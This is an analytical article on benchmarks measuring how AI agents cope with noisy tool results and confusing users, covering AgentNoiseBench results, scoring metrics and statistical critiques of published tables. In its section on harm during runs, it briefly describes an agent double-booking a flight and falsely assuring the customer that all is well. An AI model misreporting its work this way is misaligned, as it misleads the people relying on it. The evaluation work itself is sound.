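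These figures are based on problem reports, so they don't measure how often calls fail. A developer is much more likely to report a tool that fails every time than a time-out that disappears on the next attempt, and each bug report counts once, however many calls the bug affected. The researchers therefore call their mix a stress profile. Estimating a realistic failure rate would require logs from agents in use, including all the calls that worked. The mix also doesn't ensure that agents have another way to complete a task when a tool stays broken, so some of the 60% loss may come from tasks that they could no longer solve.

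### Early, midway and late noise

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of noise matters. They divided each run into early, middle and late stages and compared the effect of noise in each. They tested models from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat families, with results for four more families in an appendix. For most models, noise in the middle stage did the most damage.

They suggest that an agent treats new information cautiously at the start because it is still uncertain, and has few choices left near the end. In the middle, it makes firmer decisions based on what it has already learned, and may accept noise as reliable. The pattern appeared in several model families, so they think it is probably a general property of how agents work through a task.

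The result has simpler explanations, though. An airline agent might identify the customer early, compare flights in the middle and confirm the change at the end. If the middle contains the most calls, it may get the most noise. It may also contain the most important facts, in which case the kind of information would explain the result, not the agent's state of mind. Late noise can do less damage if the agent has already changed the database. It is unclear from the description where one stage ends and the next begins, or whether each stage had the same number of noisy calls.

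Adding noise at a fixed fraction of each run wouldn't give agents the same test either. *DynaRev* (2026) studies web agents whose users change the goal during the task, and makes the change when the agent reaches a defined milestone. On a subset of tasks, the first change came 57% of the way through a run on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. For many tasks, the point at which it came also differed widely between agents. Halfway through their runs, one agent may therefore still be searching while another is about to finish.

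Lyu and colleagues found a different pattern. For several of their perturbations, later insertion did more harm:

| Perturbation | Average loss when early, in points | Average loss when late, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative scientific terms | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| Changed units or scales | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Suggestion of an unsuitable method | 30.6 | 37.3 |

They suggest that agents have less opportunity to check and correct late errors. Their tasks have a fixed sequence of turns, so they can perturb the same turn for every model. But they altered the information given to a scientific agent, not a booking system's replies, so each finding could be right for its own tasks.

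The effect of timing probably also depends on which information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents missing information 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through a run. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file but hadn't said so. Agents that learned this at 10% produced the right file. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. When the missing detail was the name of a database table, the benefit of providing it declined more gradually with delay, because agents could find the table themselves.

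To confirm that agents are most vulnerable midway, experimenters would have to inject the same kind of fault at defined milestones, with the same number of noisy calls at each. They could save the database and the conversation at a milestone in a clean run, then continue from there several times with the fault and several times without it, so that everything before the fault is identical. To test the proposed explanation, they would also have to measure how often agents check a doubtful result at each milestone. If agents check as often in the middle as at the start, overconfidence is unlikely to be the reason.

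## Scoring agents under noise

When a benchmark repeats each task, the way researchers combine the runs into a score can make the same agent look robust or fragile.

### Success over several runs

Three measures summarise *k* runs of the same task:

- **Average success** is the share of runs that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* runs succeed.

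If each run independently succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, and a pass^4 of 0.7⁴, or 24.0%.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. pass^k suits customer service, where every customer needs the first attempt to work.

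These figures assume that the agent has a 70% chance of solving each task. If it always solved 70% of the tasks and never solved the rest, all three measures would be 70%. Researchers therefore have to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them across tasks.

The choice of metric matters even more when measuring the loss from noise. Suppose noise lowers the agent's chance of success on every task from 70% to 60%. Relative to their clean values, average success falls by 14%, pass^4 by 46% (from 24.0% to 13.0%), and pass@4 by only 2% (from 99.2% to 97.4%).

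### Absolute and relative drop

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the noisy score, in percentage points. The relative drop is this difference divided by the clean score. The table gives both for four models that Wang and colleagues tested on *τ²-Bench* tasks with tool noise. The first three used extended reasoning ("thinking") and the last did not.

| Model | Clean score | Score under tool noise | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
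|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 | 31 points | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 20 points | 25% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 13 points | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | 0.31 | 25 points | 45% |

Noise lowers GPT-5.2's scores more than o3's on both measures, but GPT-5.2 still scores higher under noise. It is therefore the better choice for this kind of work, since the size of the drop shows how sensitive an agent is to noise, not how often it succeeds.

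The two measures can also disagree. Qwen3-Max loses more points than Gemini 2.5 Flash but a smaller share of its clean score.

If a share *q* of tasks has noise like the benchmark's, an agent's expected success rate is (1 − *q*) × clean score + *q* × noisy score. By this formula, GPT-5.2 beats o3 at any *q*, while Qwen3-Max beats GPT-5.2 only when fewer than about 55% of tasks are noisy. These comparisons ignore sampling error, but they show why a benchmark should publish both scores and not only the drop between them.

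### The stability-gated score

An agent can reach the right outcome by luck. Suppose it receives the booking record for WUNA5K without the cabin class, guesses economy and tells the traveller the correct baggage allowance. A grader that checks only the answer would pass this run.

To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues define a stability-gated score, which requires every step to be valid:

```
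step(i) = 1 if step i is valid and consistent with the task's requirements
          0 otherwise

trajectory = step(1) × step(2) × ... × step(T)

gated score = trajectory × outcome
```

*T* is the number of steps, and the outcome is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. A single invalid step makes the product 0, so the guess about the cabin class would fail the run.

The rule requires the judge of the steps to be very accurate. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless 20-step run passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To pass 95% of such runs, the judge could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 390.

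An imperfect judge can also make noise look harmful when it isn't. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in either condition but needs 10 steps in clean runs and 15 in noisy ones because it has to retry some calls. With the same judge, its gated score would be about 82% without noise and 74% with it, an apparent loss of 8 points.

#### Whether recovery counts as a deviation

Wang and colleagues introduce the step check as a test for "noise-induced deviation", but their formula checks whether a step is valid and consistent with the task. A step can happen only because of noise and still be valid, such as a retry after a "service unavailable" error.

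Errors that the agent corrects are harder to classify. Suppose it starts calculating a baggage allowance from the false first-class record, then finds an economy fare on a receipt and corrects itself before it replies. A strict judge would reject the earlier step, and no later step could restore the score. Another judge might accept the earlier step as a reasonable response to a false record.

The strict reading seems too harsh for agents under noise. Noticing and correcting errors is much of what such a benchmark should measure, and the error here affected nobody. But a correction can come too late. If the agent had charged the traveller for an extra bag and then refunded her, she might still have paid a bank fee. A sensible compromise would be to fail a run if the agent never corrected an error or if the error had consequences before the agent corrected it, and to report other corrected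 errors separately.

#### Which published results use it

None of the results tables in *AgentNoiseBench* is labelled as using the gated score. Wang and colleagues name average task success over four runs as their primary measure, and they kept the original outcome graders of *τ²-Bench* and *VitaBench*. They don't identify the judge that would check each step or report how often it agrees with people. The published figures are therefore best read as ordinary success rates, which can include lucky successes and don't penalise an agent for errors it corrected.

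### Recovery, effort and harm

An agent's success rate under noise depends on both its ability to solve the task and its ability to cope with the fault. A recovery rate is meant to measure only the second. The simplest version is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent still succeeds. But if an agent solves 80% of clean tasks and 60% of tasks with a fault, it would probably have failed many of the remaining 40% without the fault. Dividing 60% by 80% adjusts for this and gives 75%, which is just 1 minus the relative drop in success rate.

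Recovery rates need to be compared with how often two clean runs agree. Kraishan reports a recovery rate of about 60% for most faults, but two clean runs agreed only slightly more often, so the rate is less poor than it sounds.

An agent's score also depends on whether researchers count recoveries per fault or per run. An agent that recovers from 90% of faults will recover from all three faults in a run only about 73% of the time, if the faults are independent.

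#### Steps and tokens

Wang and colleagues also define average steps and average tokens per run (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes), and the relative change in each under noise, but their published tables give only success rates. Step and token counts are useful, but a lower count isn't always better, because an agent that gives up after the first error, as the untrained model in Bench2Robust did, uses few steps.

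Tokens per successful task are a better guide to cost than tokens per run. Suppose an agent uses 10,000 tokens per clean run and succeeds 80% of the time, but uses 12,000 per noisy run and succeeds 60% of the time. Noise raises tokens per run by 20%, but it raises tokens per success by 60%, from 12,500 to 20,000.

Another option is to give less credit for long solutions. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of agent metrics, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a measure from navigation research called "success weighted by path length":

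SPL = average over tasks of *S* × ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ)

*S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route taken. For a tool-using agent, steps could replace distance, so an agent that solves a ten-step task in 15 steps would score 0.67. If a fault makes one retry unavoidable, the shortest solution has 11 steps, and the same run should score 0.73. Without this adjustment, the agent would lose points for a necessary retry.

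#### Harm along the way

A grader that compares databases gives a zero to every failed run, even when the consequences are very different. For example, it gives the same score to an agent that tells the customer it couldn't complete the booking and an agent that books the flight twice and assures her that everything is fine.

A benchmark can separate these cases by counting false claims of success and duplicate actions. It should report false claims as a share of failed runs, because an agent that rarely fails has few chances to make one. It should count duplic actions from the log of tool calls, because the final database may not show them, for example if the agent made a second payment and then reversed it.

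### Twelve metrics of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set of measures, based on four concerns that recur when engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other safety-critical systems. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way across repeated runs. Robustness means its performance stays steady when conditions change. Predictability means its confidence matches its chance of success. Safety, which they define narrowly, means its failures do limited damage.

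They turn these concerns into twelve metrics. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between pairs of runs |
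| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − the average edit distance between pairs of runs, as a share of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over resources such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Faults | min(accuracy with tool faults / clean accuracy, 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | min(accuracy with changed formats and interfaces / clean accuracy, 1) |
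| Robustness | Prompt | min(accuracy with reworded instructions / clean accuracy, 1) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
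| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

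The robustness formulas subtract the relative drop from 1 and cap the result at 1. On the *τ²-Bench* figures above, GPT-5.2 would score 0.75 and o3 0.81, so GPT-5.2 would again look worse despite its higher success rate under noise. The cap also biases scores slightly downward. If a perturbation has no real effect, chance will sometimes raise accuracy and sometimes lower it, but only the decreases count, so the average robustness score will be below 1.

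#### How they perturb the tests

The study tests agents on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. It omits the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempts every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero for models that allow it.

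GPT-4o rewords each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In *τ-bench*, the simulated user writes in this style throughout the conversation. The software discards versions shorter than ten characters, but the paper describes no check that the others kept every detail. A lost detail could make an agent fail a GAIA task, because the answer has to match the expected one almost exactly.

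In the environment, the researchers rename fields and parameters, change date and time formats (such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM"), and wrap tool results in an extra layer. The information stays the same.

The injection layer selects 20% of tool calls to receive a fault. Time-outs, server errors, rate limits and network errors make up 90% of the faults. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty replies, and none of the faults gives the agent a plausible but false value.

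The fault test exposes agents to far fewer faults than the nominal 20%. According to the published pseudocode, the layer makes up to three attempts to recover before it returns the error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly a one-in-five chance of receiving any fault. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle broken tools.

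**Confidence and safety.** After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checks the record of the run for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a missing identity check, and rates the severity of errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 as "high" severity and include the exposure of personal data in that range. However, the harm metric treats these scores as medium and gives them half the maximum weight, which makes the harm scores look better.

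### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA.

The individual dimensions developed differently:

- **Consistency** remained low for outcomes. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
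- **Robustness** to faults and format changes was close to the maximum for most models. Robustness to rewording varied much more, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misread request does less damage in *τ-bench*, because few sequences of tool calls make sense there, whereas on GAIA it can start an entirely different web search.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models, particularly Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate. But on *τ-bench*, most models' confidence was still no better than chance at separating successes from failures.
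- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations by recent models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on *τ-bench*.

The results for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, fit this pattern. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, but consistency scores of only 0.61 and 0.84. Its overall reliability scores are 0.79 and 0.89.

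The first edition of the study covered 14 models, according to *RFC AI Agent Security*, a policy submission by the same Princeton University group. The ICML 2026 version added newer models and corrected a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, so scores from the first edition aren't directly comparable. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's online companion, also covers 15 agents on two benchmarks. The newest model in the paper is Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, so the finding may not hold for later models.

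How the metrics work also explains part of the finding. Robustness to faults and format changes has little room to rise when most models already score close to 1. Outcome consistency is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its underlying consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the chance then rises to 90%, consistency returns to 0.64, even though the chance of five successes in a row has risen from almost zero at the start to 59%.

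Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If an agent always fails the same 30% of tasks, its operator can find those tasks and give them to a person, which isn't possible when an agent has a 30% chance of failing any task. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but customers may still be better off with a newer agent whose consistency score is unchanged.

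## What AgentNoiseBench found

Wang and colleagues count 24 models in their *AgentNoiseBench* experiments, but their main table has 25 rows for 17 models. Eight models appear twice, once with extended reasoning ("thinking") and once without, counting the standard and thinking versions of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 as one model. The models range from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to its GPT-5.2.

*AgentNoiseBench* uses a quarter of the tasks from each scenario in *τ²-Bench* and *VitaBench*. It also includes 500 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. The 500 questions involve no user, so they received only tool noise. Every agent attempted each task four times.

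### The overall losses

The table shows a selection of the main results, with the average of all 25 rows at the bottom.

| Model | *τ²-Bench*: clean | User noise | Tool noise | *VitaBench*: clean | User noise | Tool noise | Questions: clean | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
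| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| o3, thinking | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Average of all rows | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Noise lowered almost every score. The only exceptions were DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored one point higher on the questions with tool noise, and the thinking version of Doubao-Seed-1.6, which scored the same on *VitaBench* with and without user noise.

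Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 20.8%, with 24.1% on *VitaBench*, 21.2% on *τ²-Bench* and 16.8% on the questions. These must be relative drops, because the average losses in percentage points are much smaller, about 9, 14 and 7. Averaging the relative drops in the main table gives 22% for *VitaBench*, 23% for *τ²-Bench* and 19% for the questions. This barely changes the overall average, but *τ²-Bench* now has the largest drop instead of *VitaBench*.

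A single average also obscures the large difference between the two kinds of noise. On *τ²-Bench*, the average relative drop was 35% under tool noise and 11% under user noise. The midpoint is 23%, but no model had a drop close to that under both.

The newest of these models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released successors, so the scores are for an earlier generation. At least one newer paper, *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026), has used *AgentNoiseBench*. It trains agents to act reflectively and uses the benchmark to test them on noise that wasn't in their training. It reports the stability-gated metric, which requires every step to be valid, so its results aren't comparable with the ordinary success rates above.

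### Tool noise and user noise

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are substantially more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The evidence is strong on *τ²-Bench*, where all 25 rows have a lower score under tool noise than under user noise. On *VitaBench*, tool noise did more harm in 14 rows, user noise did more in five, and the scores were equal in six. The average relative drop on *VitaBench* was 24% under tool noise and 19% under user noise.

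The paper attributes the difference to which errors an agent can correct. A language model is trained on a great deal of clumsy and incomplete writing, so it can often work out what a confused customer means. But if a tool returns a false booking record, the agent can't work out the correct details, because the tool is its only source of facts about the database.

This explanation makes sense for *τ²-Bench*, where most of the facts are in the database. In *VitaBench*, users hold back some of their requirements until the agent asks, so the user is also an important source of facts. This makes it less surprising that user noise did almost as much harm as tool noise there. But the explanation assumes that the two kinds of noise were about equally strong, and nobody has measured them on a common scale. For example, a "service unavailable" error removes a whole record, while the published example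 of an ambiguous request removes only a few words.

The detailed results suggest that strength matters. The appendix has separate tables for airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench* and for food-delivery and in-store tasks from *VitaBench*. Averaged over the five types of each kind of noise, tool noise lowered retail scores by 25 points and user noise lowered them by 11. Both kinds lowered airline scores by about 12 points, so the large gap on *τ²-Bench* can't come from the airline tasks. Both lowered in-store scores by about 11 points.

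Results from other benchmarks differ on whether user noise or tool noise does more harm. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) perturbs different stages of tool calling in 15,456 test cases, and agents did especially badly when it changed what the tools returned. In Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, user noise did more harm. The eight most robust agents on that leaderboard kept 97–100% of their clean accuracy under tool faults, but 84–98% when requests were reworded. The Princeton test retries most faults before the agent sees them, so its tool noise is very mild. Either kind of noise can therefore do more harm, depending on how much of it the experimenters inject.

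### The most harmful types

The next table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, for each type of noise. It covers 16 or 17 rows per domain and compares each noisy score with the clean score in the same appendix table.

| Noise | Airline | Retail | Food delivery | In-store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: ambiguous | −14 | −18 | −3 | −16 |
| User: inconsistent | −14 | −14 | +1 | −18 |
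| User: redundant | −15 | −8 | +4 | −10 |
| User: topic drift | −14 | −10 | +5 | −6 |
| User: boundary probing | 0 | −6 | +6 | −4 |
| Tool: execution failure | −14 | −40 | −27 | −16 |
| Tool: incomplete | −17 | −33 | −5 | −26 |
| Tool: erroneous | −1 | −24 | −6 | −3 |
| Tool: misleading | −14 | −20 | −3 | −10 |
| Tool: redundant | −15 | −7 | −2 | 0 |

Of the types of tool noise, Wang and colleagues single out execution failures, which lowered scores the most overall, to an average of 0.31. Incomplete results lowered retail scores by 33 points, a large drop for an effect the paper describes as relatively mild. In the in-store tasks, they lowered scores more than execution failures did in 13 of the 16 rows.

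An agent may find a missing record easier to handle than a damaged one, because an error message is a clear sign that something is wrong. That would explain the in-store results but not the food-delivery results, where failures lowered scores by 27 points and incomplete results by only 5. The difference could also depend on which fields the generator removed, or on how often a failure made the task impossible, since the paper doesn't explain how it checked that the tasks stayed solvable.

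AgentNoiseBench describes contradictory instructions as the most harmful type of user noise and says that ambiguity causes only minor drops. It suggests that models use their general knowledge to fill in details that vague users leave out. The results in the appendix don't support this ranking. In retail, ambiguity did more harm than contradiction in all 17 rows. Across the four domains, ambiguity lowered scores by 13 points on average and contradiction by 11. The two were about equally harmful in the airline tasks, and contradiction was slightly worse in the in-store tasks.

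The retail result makes sense if vague requests leave out details that only the user knows. An agent can guess from general knowledge that someone who asks about "bags" means luggage, but not which of two jackets a customer wants to return. It has to ask, and if it guesses instead, it will often change the wrong item.

The gains in food delivery are much harder to interpret. Four of the five forms of user noise appear to have helped on average, and o3's score rose from 39% to 56% when users added redundant text. Repeating a request might help an agent notice a requirement it would otherwise miss. But the paper has two clean scores, and the size of the gain depends on which one is used for comparison.

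### Irregularities in the tables

The clean food-delivery scores in the user-noise and tool-noise tables differ in 14 of the 15 rows they share, averaging 38% in the first table and 47% in the second. The average score under user noise in these rows is 40%, so user noise either raised performance by about two points or lowered it by about seven, depending on which clean average is the baseline. In the main table, user noise lowered nearly every model's score on *VitaBench* as a whole.

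Several other sets of numbers also need an explanation that the paper doesn't give:

- In the airline tasks, every model has exactly the same score with boundary probing as in the clean condition. The same is true of redundant tool results in the in-store tasks.
- Also in the airline tasks, 15 of 16 models have the same score with ambiguous requests as with misleading tool results, and GPT-4.1's two scores differ by only 0.1 points. The scores for redundant requests and redundant tool results match for 15 of 16 models too.
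- On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-3.5 Turbo have identical scores in all six conditions.
- In the in-store tool-noise table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking version of Qwen3-Max have identical scores in all six conditions.

A model's score with noise can equal its score without noise by chance, or because the noise had no effect. This is very unlikely to happen for all 16 models at once, particularly when each ran every task four times. The matching columns have the same scores but different printed margins of error.

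The duplicates affect some conclusions more than others. We can't tell from the airline results whether ambiguous requests do more harm than misleading records, because the two columns are practically the same. The zeros for boundary probing and redundant results are weak evidence that agents cope well with them. The large losses from execution failures in retail don't depend on any of the duplicated numbers.

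GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores are also inconsistent. Its clean score is 0.18 on HotpotQA and 0.44 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but its average in the main table is 0.17, lower than either. The *τ²-Bench* averages have a similar problem. GPT-5.2 scored 79% on the airline tasks and 73% on the retail tasks, but 81% overall. o3 scored 77% and 80%, but 70% overall. The overall scores can't be averages of these airline and retail results alone, so readers can't fully check them against the appendix.

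Neither the ICML 2026 abstract nor its lay summary mentions corrections to any of these tables. Both omit the 20.8% figure and report only that agents are sensitive to realistic disruptions.

### How precise the scores are

Outside the column for erroneous tool results, almost all the airline scores are multiples of 1/48. *τ²-Bench* has 50 airline tasks, and a quarter of that is 12.5, so the sample was probably 12 tasks with four runs each, or 48 runs.

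If an agent has a 60% chance of success in each of 48 independent runs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 48) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

Four runs of the same task tend to end the same way, so they provide less information about other tasks than four runs of different tasks would. In the extreme case, an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The 48 runs then contain only 12 independent results, and the standard error is

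√(0.6 × 0.4 / 12) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

The uncertainty about how an agent would do on airline tasks in general is therefore between 7 and 14 points. The paper reports margins of 1.5 to 2.9 points for these scores and describes such margins as standard deviations over several runs. Margins that small are also hard to reconcile with 12 tasks, because one extra success changes a single run's score by 8.3 points. If three runs have the same score and a fourth solves one more task, the standard deviation is 3.6 points. Any larger disagreement between the runs increases it, so four runs can't produce a standard deviation of 2 points.

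The clean retail scores, apart from o3's, are multiples of 1/112, which fits 28 tasks with four runs each. With 112 runs and a success rate near 70%, the standard error would be at least 4 points. Many of the noisy retail scores can't be simple success rates from 112 runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3-0324's score with ambiguous requests is 47.8%, but 53 successes would give 47.3% and 54 would give 48.2%.

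The question-answering results should be more precise because they use 500 questions. Even if all four attempts at each question had the same outcome, the standard error would be only about two points.

Small differences between individual models on the interactive tasks mean very little. An airline score could easily fall from 60% to 50% by chance. The averages over 16 models are less noisy because luck in individual runs partly cancels out, but all the models attempted the same few tasks. If the 12 airline tasks happen to be unusually sensitive to missing data, every model's score will reflect that.

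### Whether reasoning helps

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They report that thinking models were less robust than non-thinking ones in most scenarios, with food delivery as an exception. After examining the agents' reasoning, they suggest that this is because thinking models often treat noise as an important clue and build a convincing but false argument around it. They attribute this tendency to training data that developers have cleaned of most noise.

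The fairest test is to compare models with their own non-thinking versions, because thinking and non-thinking models otherwise differ in many ways. The main table allows this for eight models. Here are their average relative drops:

| Test | Without thinking | With thinking | Models with a smaller drop when thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench*, tool noise | 37% | 33% | 6 of 8 |
| *τ²-Bench*, user noise | 11% | 10% | 4 of 8 |
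| *VitaBench*, tool noise | 27% | 25% | 5 of 8 |
| *VitaBench*, user noise | 21% | 18% | 4 of 8 |
| Questions, tool noise | 21% | 21% | 5 of 8 |

None of these comparisons shows that thinking makes agents clearly less robust. Under tool noise on *τ²-Bench*, the biggest difference in favour of thinking is for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which lost 32% of its score without thinking and 22% with it. GLM-4.6 lost 35% without thinking and 25% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost slightly more with thinking (47%) than without it (45%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's two rows are nearly the same in every column, so they add little to the comparison.

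The evidence that thinking helps is weak too. If each of the eight models were equally likely to have a smaller or larger drop with thinking, six or more would have a smaller one about 14% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ten-point difference on *τ²-Bench* has a standard error of about seven points, even if the scores are based on as many as 70 tasks.

The result also depends on the measure. Five of the eight models lost more percentage points under tool noise on *τ²-Bench* with thinking than without it, because they started from higher clean scores. Qwen3-Max lost 31 points with thinking and 23 without, but its noisy score was still much higher with thinking, 0.56 against 0.34. All eight models did at least as well under tool noise on this benchmark with thinking as without it, so cost and speed would be the only reasons to switch it off for this kind of work.

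Some of the detailed results fit the paper's claim. In the airline tasks, thinking models lost an average of 19% of their clean scores under tool noise, and the other models lost 15%. But in retail, thinking models lost slightly less than the others, 34% against 36%. Both comparisons are also between different sets of models.

More capable agents seem to have been somewhat more robust. On *τ²-Bench*, the average relative drop under tool noise was 29% for the nine rows with clean scores of at least 0.70 and 39% for the eight rows with clean scores below 0.57. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a lucky clean score makes the drop look larger. Clean scores don't measure reasoning ability alone, however.

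#### Distractors and missing facts

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also gives a pessimistic account of reasoning models. It examines how they fail when their context contains distractors, meaning text that doesn't help with the question. This sounds like the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe, in which a model reasons from an irrelevant detail to a wrong answer.

But distractors are only one kind of noise. They add text and usually leave the necessary facts in place, so a model can succeed by ignoring them. Execution failures and incomplete results remove facts, so an agent has to notice what is missing and find it elsewhere. Reasoning could plausibly do harm when there are distractors and help when facts are missing.

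On in-store tasks, thinking models lose 22% of their clean score when tool results contain misleading notes, the closest thing to distractors, while other models lose 17%. Thinking models lose less than the others when results are incomplete (36% compared with 56%) and when execution fails (24% compared with 35%).

But in the airline, retail and food-delivery tasks, misleading notes hurt thinking models slightly less than the others. If rationalising noise were the main reason for thinking models' losses, misleading notes should have hurt them more in most domains. The transcripts may well contain cases of such rationalising, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred or whether non-thinking models made the same mistake less often.

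A better experiment would test one model at several reasoning budgets with the same prepared noise. It would separate noise that adds text from noise that removes facts, and count how often the model relied on a false detail. Repeating this with several models would show whether extra reasoning helps or harms under each kind of noise.

### What the entropy analysis measures

To find out how noise affects an agent during a run, Wang and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty at each step. They used entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text:

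H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. If there are two equally likely options, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If an agent gives one option a probability of 100%, the entropy is zero.

AgentNoiseBench compared entropy in clean runs, runs with user noise and runs with tool noise, using 50 trajectories sampled from six scenarios. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent gathered information. With user noise, it was very high at the first step. With tool noise, it became relatively high in the middle of the run and stayed high until late in the run. The paper attributes the user-noise pattern to the effort of working out what the user wants, and the tool-noise pattern to false information that makes it hard to build a reliable argument.

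The test's design partly explains the timing, since a confusing opening message can affect the first step, while a faulty tool result can only affect the agent after it has called a tool. More interestingly, uncertainty stays high after tool noise, which suggests that agents don't fully recover from it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis shows correlations and gives limited insight into causes. High entropy doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is reasoning badly. After a "service unavailable" error, an agent should be less certain about what to do next, because it could sensibly retry, use another tool or ask the customer. Low entropy can be worse, because an agent that relies on a false record may be very confident and still give the traveller the wrong baggage allowance.

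Some of the difference in entropy could also come from the mix of tasks rather than the agent's state after the noise. Easy runs end early, so later steps come disproportionately from long, difficult runs. If noise makes agents take more steps, the late parts of the noisy and clean curves may contain different mixes of tasks. The sample is also small, with about eight trajectories per scenario if each trajectory was run in all three conditions.

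To test whether uncertainty causes failures, researchers could compare successful and failed runs of the same task under the same noise. If entropy rises equally in both, the rise suggests that the agent has detected something unusual but doesn't explain why some runs fail. Researchers could also save a run just after a false tool result, replace that result with the true one and continue from there. If entropy falls and the agent succeeds more often, the false result contributed to both the higher entropy and the failures. This still wouldn't show that uncertainty itself caused the failures, since an agent can fail by relying on false information, however certain it is about the next step.

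## How agents respond to visible and silent tool failures

After a visible error, an agent has to decide whether to retry, use another source or stop. If the tool fails silently, for example by returning a record with the wrong cabin class, the agent has no reason to do any of this until it notices the mistake.

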